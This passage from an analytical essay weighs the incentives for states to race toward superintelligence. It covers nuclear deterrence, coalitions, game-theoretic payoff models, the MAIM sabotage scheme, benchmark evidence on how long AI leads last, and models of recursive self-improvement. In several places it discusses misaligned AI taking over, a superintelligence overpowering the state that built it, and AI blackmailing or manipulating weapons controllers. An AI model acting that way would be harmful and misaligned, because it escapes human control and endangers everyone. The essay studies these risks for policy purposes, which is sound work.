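Slow adoption also weakens Christiano's argument, so sceptics can't rely equally on both. He expects rivals to be strong when the final stage begins because weaker AI will already have transformed their economies. If adoption takes decades, that transformation won't have happened yet, and a company that used AI mainly for its own research could face governments and armies that had barely changed.

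### Nuclear retaliation

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that a Cold War superpower that attacked the other could expect the defender to destroy it in a second strike. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks AI is unlikely to change this. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he points to North Korea. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade or make Kim Jong Un give up his weapons. Fearon infers that even enormous growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

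To escape retaliation, a leader would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that left the other side with nothing to fire. For the first strike to work against a well-prepared opponent, the leader would have to do all of the following at almost the same moment:

- find and destroy every missile submarine at sea;
- find and destroy the mobile launchers, the bombers (some of them in the air) and any hidden stocks of weapons;
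- blind or deceive the warning systems, so that the defender did not fire while the attack was on its way;
- stop any surviving crews, and any automatic system like the Soviet "dead hand", from launching without their leaders.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* provides a simple way to see how reliable the strike would have to be. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the chance that the strike succeeds, V is the value of success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. The strike pays if

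πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0,

so the prize must be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that the defender has 100 submarines and launchers, that each has the same independent chance of escaping, that even one survivor would do the full damage, and that the attack itself costs nothing. The threshold then depends heavily on small differences in reliability:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Value of success needed to justify the strike |
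|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 1.7 times the damage from retaliation |
| 99.9% | 90% | about a tenth of the damage |
| 99.99% | 99% | about a hundredth of the damage |

Real failures would be correlated, since one fault in the leader's sensors could hide every submarine at once. The leader would also have to know how reliable its strike would be. Fearon doubts that it could, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real opponent. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, goes further and argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable even for quantum computers, especially if the defender adds decoys.

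A cyberattack on the command system might avoid some of these problems. Fearon replies that defenders can disconnect the system from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. A successful attack would probably disable the weapons only for a while, so the leader would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

Those who expect a decisive advantage think superintelligence could solve these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, and of AI that could locate every mobile launcher. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also lists better tracking of nuclear forces among the dangers, and treats it as a reason for restraint. Aschenbrenner imagines a defence with thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

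Fearon thinks a defender has cheaper countermeasures. It could move submarines to inland lakes, where the ships that hunt them can't go. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he thinks nuclear war might then be one of the smaller problems. He objects that people can't usefully compare policies if they may assume an AI has any ability physics allows, so he looks for limits that would hold for any intelligence. For example, an AI can't predict which route a general will choose by tossing coins in private.

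Fearon argues convincingly that a disarming strike would be very hard, but less convincingly that no superintelligence could ever manage one. Much of his case depends on measures that defenders have yet to take, and he accepts that their speed would depend on politics and organisation. In a takeoff of a few months, a defender would mostly have to rely on the forces it already had, and it might not know that it needed to hurry. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust, but the Modern War Institute warns that rivals may have no comparable way to tell when superintelligence has arrived.

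RAND analysts have warned that AI could weaken deterrence well before a disarming strike became possible. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes their finding that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". A follower could therefore believe it was in danger even if it was safe from conquest.

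A leader could still gain a lot even if its rivals have secure nuclear forces. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country will accept a high risk to save its government but not to keep a minor piece of territory. It is less clear how much risk it would accept to protect its AI programme. Suppose the leader quietly sabotaged a rival's data centres whenever the rival got close. If the rival wouldn't risk nuclear war over them, the leader could stay ahead permanently without having to locate the rival's nuclear-armed submarines. That would still meet the definition of a decisive advantage in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. But if the rival saw AI as essential to its survival, its nuclear threat would be much more credible.

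Countries without nuclear weapons may hold out in other ways. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War shows how quickly a country with a technological lead can destroy an army. Governing a hostile population is a different task, but a leader in AI could skip it if it only wanted to shut down foreign AI projects.

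### Joining forces against the leader

States have often formed alliances against a dangerous power. AI rivals could likewise pool their research, money and chips. If the leader had twice as much computing power as each of three followers, the three together would have 50% more than the leader. Rivals could also withhold what the leader can't make for itself. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, so even a dominant American company depends on foreign cooperation.

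Whether such a coalition would form depends on more than the leader's strength. Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against threats, which they judge by a power's nearness, aggressiveness and ability to attack as well as its strength. American allies control much of the chip supply, and they would be unlikely to side with China unless they feared the United States more.

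The leader can also offer other countries a share of the benefits to stay out. Mateusz quotes Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies should share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China itself a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence. A country that expects to lose anyway may prefer such an offer to joining a risky alliance.

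A coalition may also form too late, because governments can take years to agree on a joint programme and may not see the need for one until the takeoff is well under way. The threat of a coalition therefore does more to restrain a leader that pulls away over several years than one that does so in months. The threat may also encourage the leader to hide its progress.

### What follows for the risk worth taking

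If rivals can keep up or hold out, W is smaller. In the earlier example with q = 0.95 and C = 9, reducing W from 1 to 0.1 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 14.5% to 6.0%.

It should fall further still, because that rule assumes that winning removes the danger from the rival's project. A leader without a decisive advantage can't stop the rival, whose project would go ahead either way with the same chance of ending safely. If the two risks are independent, racing is worth

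sq − (1 − sq)C,

while holding back is still worth q(1 − W) − (1 − q)C. When the two are equal, q cancels out, which leaves

highest acceptable risk = W / (1 + C).

With W = 0.1 and C = 9, the limit is 1%. The leader can no longer justify its own risk by saying that its rival would be more careless, because beating the rival wouldn't make the rival's AI any safer. (The leader might still help by sharing its safety methods, which can spread in the same ways as its other discoveries.)

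These figures apply to finishing a short time behind the winner. Most arguments for a small W assume that the follower keeps trying, and a country that gave up for good might eventually be many years behind. Bauschard, who thinks people exaggerate the benefits of a lead, still says the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable and that customers switch between them on cost and convenience, so no company is likely to gain a lasting monopoly. This makes second place more tolerable for a country, but it gives companies a separate reason to hurry, because customers could leave whenever a competitor releases something better, and a company could have only a few months to profit from a discovery before others copy it. The race then becomes a long series of smaller ones. A company that accepted an extra 0.5% chance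 of catastrophe with each release would run a total risk of about 9.5% over 20 releases.

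## The case that racing for a decisive advantage defeats itself

Under the decision rule, a bigger prize justifies a bigger gamble. With C at 9, as in the earlier example, moving from a small prize (W = 0.1) to a winner-take-all one justifies another 8.5 percentage points of risk. Critics of the race reply that the risk grows along with the prize. If whatever makes superintelligence decisive also adds more than those 8.5 points to the chance of catastrophe, a decisive prize is a worse reason to race than a modest one.

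Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue from their opponents' premises that racing defeats itself. They grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that states care most about their own survival. They then ask how such states would behave during the race.

### Why a decisive prize makes the race more dangerous

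A state that expects to end up at a rival's mercy has good reason to stop the rival's project before it succeeds. Nuclear weapons discourage an all-out attack, but a government might think it could carry out a limited one, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, without escalation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its own project, but its data centres and their electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, which would mean the race was so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work. Chinese spying would not help the United States either, because it would let China keep up if it worked and give China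 more reason to attack if it failed.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly fought the leader, though players who risk nothing may be quicker to fight than governments. Rendall and colleagues list war among the three great dangers of a race, along with being overtaken and losing control, but they see reasons to doubt that a state would attack first. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until somebody builds it, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over research that looks harmless. This could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, though, and the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race could also worsen the already dangerous dispute over the island.

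These doubts weaken the argument for restraint as well as the argument about war, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to attack over it or to sign a treaty against it.

Loss of control is the danger most closely tied to how large an advantage superintelligence would give. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence is decisive, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. Their reason is that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, which leaves little time to check whether the old methods of control still work. They think a leader is less likely to pull ahead gradually, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, because the losing states would see the result coming and have time to intervene, and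 because the gains would spread across borders.

Even if the AI system were perfectly obedient, an American victory might put so much power in a few hands that it ended the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. Racing adds to this danger because the project would have to be quick and secret, which would leave the public and the legislature little chance to shape it.

Katzke and Futerman put no numbers on any of these dangers. They make a good case that the risk rises with the prize, but they don't show that it rises fast enough to outweigh the prize.

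### The costs and benefits of coming first

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of a race understate its costs and overstate its benefits. (Dung also co-wrote the papers by Rendall and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, so much of this case comes from a small circle of people.)

AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. A misaligned system could take over. Someone could use an aligned one for terrible ends. A state could start a war to stop its rival. A series of smaller shocks could bring society down. People could gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors were doing the same. Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the first danger, so a winner with a perfectly aligned system would still face the other four, some of them for years.

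Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers get only half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of racing, that slowing down would also slow safety research because it needs advanced models to study. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps the developer from stopping after a bad result. Laws, treaties and public debate take time too, and better models can do little to speed them up.

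On the benefits, they doubt that any single step forward would be decisive. A developer at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. To get far enough ahead, it would also have to prevent theft. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while stopping a determined and well-funded state requires level 5. An intelligence explosion could produce a large enough gap, but it would also reduce the chance that any human stayed in control of the winning system.

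Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that they think supporters of racing assume. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race because of its downsides, and the payoff for racing alone because its benefits are doubtful. Katzke and Futerman use different numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma. Each column of the table has its own scale, and the bottom row shows how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before holding back is the better choice.

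| Payoff to one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Race while the rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Hold back while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence needed to hold back | no level is enough | a tie even at 100% | more than 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is technically true, but with their numbers racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case therefore needs a further reason for restraint, and they mention two possibilities. Human extinction might be far worse than a rival's victory, and cooperation could bring further gains, such as joint safety research. If those gains raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4,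 a state should hold back once it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman find that a much lower probability is enough, because they assume that mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing for superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start the race it fears losing, though public behaviour is weak evidence about whether a secret project exists.

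### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted earlier warning of a "strategic monopoly", want to use the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others disable the project. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. A state that expects this response has little reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect wrecking a project to cost much less than outrunning it.

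One weakness of MAIM is that saboteurs can hit a data centre but can't easily stop people from inventing better algorithms and chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because developers will eventually be able to advance without huge data centres in known places.

The gentler forms of sabotage may also stop working. A leading project could use its own AI to find and repair the flaws that hackers exploit, which would leave its rivals with only missiles. They would then have to threaten to attack a nuclear power's territory. The threat would deter only if it was credible, and then a mistake could be disastrous. For example, a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous training run was under way there.

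Deterrence also requires both sides to know roughly which projects would provoke an attack, and the answer changes as the technology improves. The start of a decisive training run is much harder to recognize than a nuclear missile launch. Finally, states under MAIM would want AI systems that could outwit and resist a powerful enemy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that training systems for this purpose could make the systems more inclined to seek power.

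They don't reject the scheme outright, because a race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. They think deterrence deserves the most attention if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seems imminent. But a state that can watch a rival's project closely enough to sabotage it at the right moment can probably also tell whether the rival is keeping a promise not to start one. Much of the intelligence needed for MAIM would therefore also help enforce a treaty.

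### When restraint is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues turn the argument for restraint into a model that shows when a selfish state would pause. It has two states, and one of them, the frontrunner, may be ahead. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). This is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. The 15% chance of catastrophe applies only if the winner raced.

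Let p be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − p) − 1.

Comparing these thresholds for the two states gives four possible situations: both race, both pause, only the laggard races, or they face a trust dilemma. The table applies the formulas to a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

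| Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust dilemma | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 70% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

As C rises, states move from left to right. A smaller prize makes them move at lower values of C. When W is 0.7 instead of 1 and the states are equal, the trust dilemma begins at C = 0.8 rather than 1.6, and both states pause once C exceeds 5.9 rather than 8.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers these thresholds, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. When W is 1 and σ is 0.2, the thresholds for equal states are 0.8 and 2.2.

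A frontrunner that is far ahead in capability can pause and probably still win. The laggard has more reason to gamble. If its chance of winning is 10%, being the only one to race raises that to 33%. This adds only five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, because in the model a state's system is dangerous only if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are level. Their formulas support this in one sense, because a mutual race can then persist up to a C of 8.9. But the range of C in which racing is the only stable outcome is wider when the frontrunner's chance of winning is 70% than when the states are level.

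All of these figures depend on the 15%, which in the model sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains from it. The number comes from surveys about danger, which didn't measure how much time a state saves by accepting that danger. A higher risk makes it easier to keep a mutual pause going but harder to pause alone, because a rival that races is also much faster. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the limits of the trust dilemma would be 2.9 and 5.2 at a 5% risk, and 0.6 and 21 at a 30% risk.

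The model is generous to pausing, because a state that pauses and then wins runs no risk at all. If its system still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing gave the same speed advantage as before, a mutual pause between equal states would become stable at a C of 2.7 instead of 1.6. (Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people can build it safely.)

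The restriction to two options matters even more. Suppose equal states are pausing, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. For each of them, continuing to pause is worth 0.50 and an all-out race is worth 0.45, so the pause looks stable. But a state that secretly took a 5% risk to gain a third of the speed advantage could expect 0.53. Small violations can therefore ruin an agreement that would survive the threat of a full race, and such violations would be harder for inspectors to detect. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state keeps developing but takes more care, and expect it to be the rational choice in some circumstances.

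### The reply that waiting protects nobody

The best reply to all this comes from David Tan, a finance researcher. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he analyses a race that is already under way between two equally careful states. The first to deploy gets the whole prize, but a catastrophe would hit both. On the scale used so far, and with I as the cost of deployment, going first is worth

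s − (1 − s)C − I,

while letting the rival go first is worth

−(1 − s)C.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever s is greater than I, no matter how large C is.

If s = 0.85, I = 0.05 and C = 9, going first is worth −0.55 and following is worth −1.35. Each state therefore hurries to deploy, although both would be better off at 0 if neither did. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". With these values of s and I, the region covers every C above 5.3, so a worse catastrophe makes the race worse for both states without discouraging either from racing.

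Nuclear deterrence works because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. In Tan's race, a state that waits faces the same danger as one that deploys, and also gives up the prize. Tan accepts that a high C could keep two states from starting a race, but argues that it can't stop a race in which each side already assumes the other will accelerate.

The result is the special case of the decision rule where q equals s. An actor whose project is as safe as its rival's adds no danger by going first, so going first is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth more than the cost of deployment. This changes if waiting makes the eventual system safer. If the rival needed longer and used the time to halve the risk from 15% to 7.5%, going first would be worthwhile only if C was below about 10.7. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time but compares the two states at the same moment,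 so a state that waits gains no safety from the delay.

Tan adds that if each side thinks itself the more careful, a larger C makes both more eager to deploy.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what a state gets by holding back alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival still wins 18% of the time when σ is 0.1, and then builds superintelligence safely. This small chance is the only reason pausing alone can be the better choice when C is high. Without it, racing against a racing rival would be better at every value of C, as Tan says.

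The two models lead to different predictions about the effect of a frightening accident. Roussel and colleagues expect growing fear of AI to bring a moratorium closer, citing opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that people are more worried, but not that any government now considers catastrophe worse, relative to losing the race, than it did before. Tan expects an accident to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs.

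Governments could make developers deposit a large sum and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentives would require a deposit twice as large as each side's loss from a global catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Governments could also guarantee the loser part of the prize. In the example above, going first is no longer worthwhile once the follower's share reaches about 47%. It is hard to see who could make a state with a decisive advantage hand over nearly half of what it had won.

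### How bad losing is, and whether rivals can check

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as human extinction, it will build the system and endanger everyone, because 10% is less than 20%.

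Two things could change its decision. It would hold back if it saw extinction as more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance and expected China to keep control of its own system (counting only these two dangers). It would also hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. The first change raises C relative to W, and the second depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

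Long before AI, people disagreed about whether extinction was worse than defeat. Some in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". But the physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere and end humanity.

The value of C also determines how much checking is necessary. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification needn't be perfect, since a state in a trust dilemma only has to find its rival's restraint likely enough. The payoffs of Roussel and colleagues show how likely that is. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state should pause if it puts the chance that its rival is pausing above the following levels:

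| Cost of catastrophe | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| C = 2 | 79% |
| C = 4 | 31% |
| C = 8 | 3% |

At C = 8, a state needs hardly any evidence that its rival is holding back to justify holding back too. At C = 2, it needs good inspections. When C is below about 1.6, it should race even if it is certain that the rival has paused.

Arms control often fails because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping the agreement without learning secrets that would weaken its defences. Katzke and Futerman think this kind of inspection would be nearly impossible for military AI in general but much easier for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need some of the world's largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. But companies also use large data centres for ordinary AI, so inspectors would have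 to find out what the machines were computing as well as where they were.

Verification may also become harder with time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms and training spread over many sites could make a project much harder to detect. According to Tan, reliable monitoring could calm both sides while superintelligence was still far off, but the side that was behind might rush out an unsafe system if it learned its rival was about to succeed. An agreement would therefore be easiest to verify early on, but that is also when political leaders are most likely to think they don't need one.

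## How long leads last now, and whether AI research by AI widens them

Among AI models that the public can use, leads are now much shorter than in 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took the highest score. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

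Companies lead for longer than this suggests, because the count treats each model separately and a company's new model often replaces its own previous one in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then its o1 led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. The count also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if the increase is too small to distinguish from noise.

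The closest rivals have nearly equal scores on this index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 seven weeks later. Some other American companies are much further behind. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 in April 2026, less than GPT-5 had scored the previous August.

Other rankings differ. According to Stanford HAI (2026), xAI was second in March 2026 on Arena, where people vote on which AI model they prefer. The top four companies were within 25 points of one another on a scale inspired by chess ratings, so by the usual chess formula the first would beat the fourth in only about 53% of votes. These votes may not reflect differences in the ability to do research, which matter most in a takeoff. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its own index.

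### How far behind the followers are

Most of the evidence on followers concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are mostly Chinese, while the best closed models are American. Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

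This test is lenient. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, outscored every model released before Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so by the stricter test it was five months behind at release.

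The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, which also suggests that four months is a low estimate.

The lag also depends on what the test measures. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups have compared it with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, made an overall assessment. The last row of the table uses ECI scores to show the first closed model that scored at least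 as high as GLM-5.2.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Overall government assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 |

The lag is longer on the network attack than on the short tasks. If that is generally true, short tests will understate how far followers lag in AI research, which also takes long chains of steps. But AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also notes that GLM-5.2 might have done slightly better with more effort to bring out its abilities.

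Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity, so followers seem to have narrowed the gap. But they had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements AISI had seen. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, the newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model in cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind. That figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown since the summer.

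The best estimate of the American lead over China is about six months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed Chinese model from May 2026, scored 153.2 on the ECI, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro, which was released six months earlier. CAISI found the same lag for GLM-5.2, and ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months. Trump's figure of a year is about twice as long.

The difference in computing power is larger, at least for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took just under 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released eight months earlier, is nearly seven times as high, though it calls that figure speculative. V4-Pro also used less than half as much computing power as GPT-4 did in 2023, yet scored about 24 points higher. Better methods can therefore make up for a large shortage of computing power, as long as followers can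 learn them. In a takeoff, a country's total stock of chips would matter more than any one training run, because it would limit how many AI researchers the country could run and how many experiments they could do.

### What public models leave out

All these lags compare release dates, but a developer can use a model long before releasing it. If the leader holds a model back for L months and the follower holds its equivalent back for F months, then

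true lead = public lead + L − F.

If a leader releases its model three months after finishing it and a follower waits one month, a public lead of four months means a true lead of six. If both wait equally long, the public lead equals the true lead.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores.

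The error could become very large if a leader stopped releasing its best models, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. L would then grow every month. Followers would seem to catch up with the leader's last public model while falling further behind its best one. Someone looking only at public scores could not tell whether the leader had stalled or was withholding better models.

### Whether the gap is growing

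If AI research by AI were already widening leads, the capability gap should grow with each generation of models. As a rough check, the table compares the ECI scores of four leading Chinese models with that of the best American model available on the day each came out.

| Chinese model | Release | Its score | Best American score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.6 | 153.4 | 6.8 |
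| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.4 | 154.7 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | 157.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | 161.3 | 8.1 |

The last gap is the widest, but the uncertainty range for a single score spans about ten points. Release timing also affects the gap, which grew from 6.5 to 9.9 points when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out.

Comparisons over longer periods suggest the gap has widened slightly. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. But the lag in cybersecurity shrank over part of the same period, so these figures are not good evidence that leaders have begun to pull away.

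### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models heavily. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If writing code took half of a researcher's time, making it instant would at most double the pace of research.

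*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other signs of the effect. Technical workers in one survey thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of roughly 4 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures all show increases, but they are self-reports or counts of code, and neither measures how many useful discoveries AI helps to make.

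The paper asks when such help would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI makes progress faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Better AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI. The strength of this loop is

r × u × k,

where r is the return on research, u is how much one more ECI point raises research productivity, and k is how strongly ECI scores respond to better methods. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

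The return r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, where efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They put k at 6.5, so halving the computing power needed adds about 4.5 points. The loop would then sustain itself if u were at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that u has been around 9% since coding agents arrived.

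At 9%, the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6. One extra point of capability eventually produces about 0.6 of another, which produces about 0.3 more, and so on, for a total of 2.4 points including the first. AI can therefore more than double the long-run effect of an outside improvement without causing an explosion. At 15%, each point would produce another full point, so the additions would never shrink.

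The estimated threshold changes greatly with the assumed growth rates, and the fivefold growth in effort is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. They note that research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months.

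| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Value of u needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11% |

In the second row, the estimated 9% would already be enough. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough is reasonable given its central figures, but someone who trusted the faster estimate of efficiency growth could conclude that it already is.

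The loop may also weaken as it runs if research runs short of good data, chips for experiments, or people with the judgement to choose what to try. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential, because adding more agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, and it considers itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people still set the direction. In METR (2026), two authors write that the evidence for any bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their calibration a very loose first draft.

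A short acceleration could still matter in a race. Suppose training depends on two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double, a gain of about 4.5 points. That is more than half the current American lead over China, so a leader could noticeably extend its lead before the acceleration ended, provided its rival could not copy the improvement.

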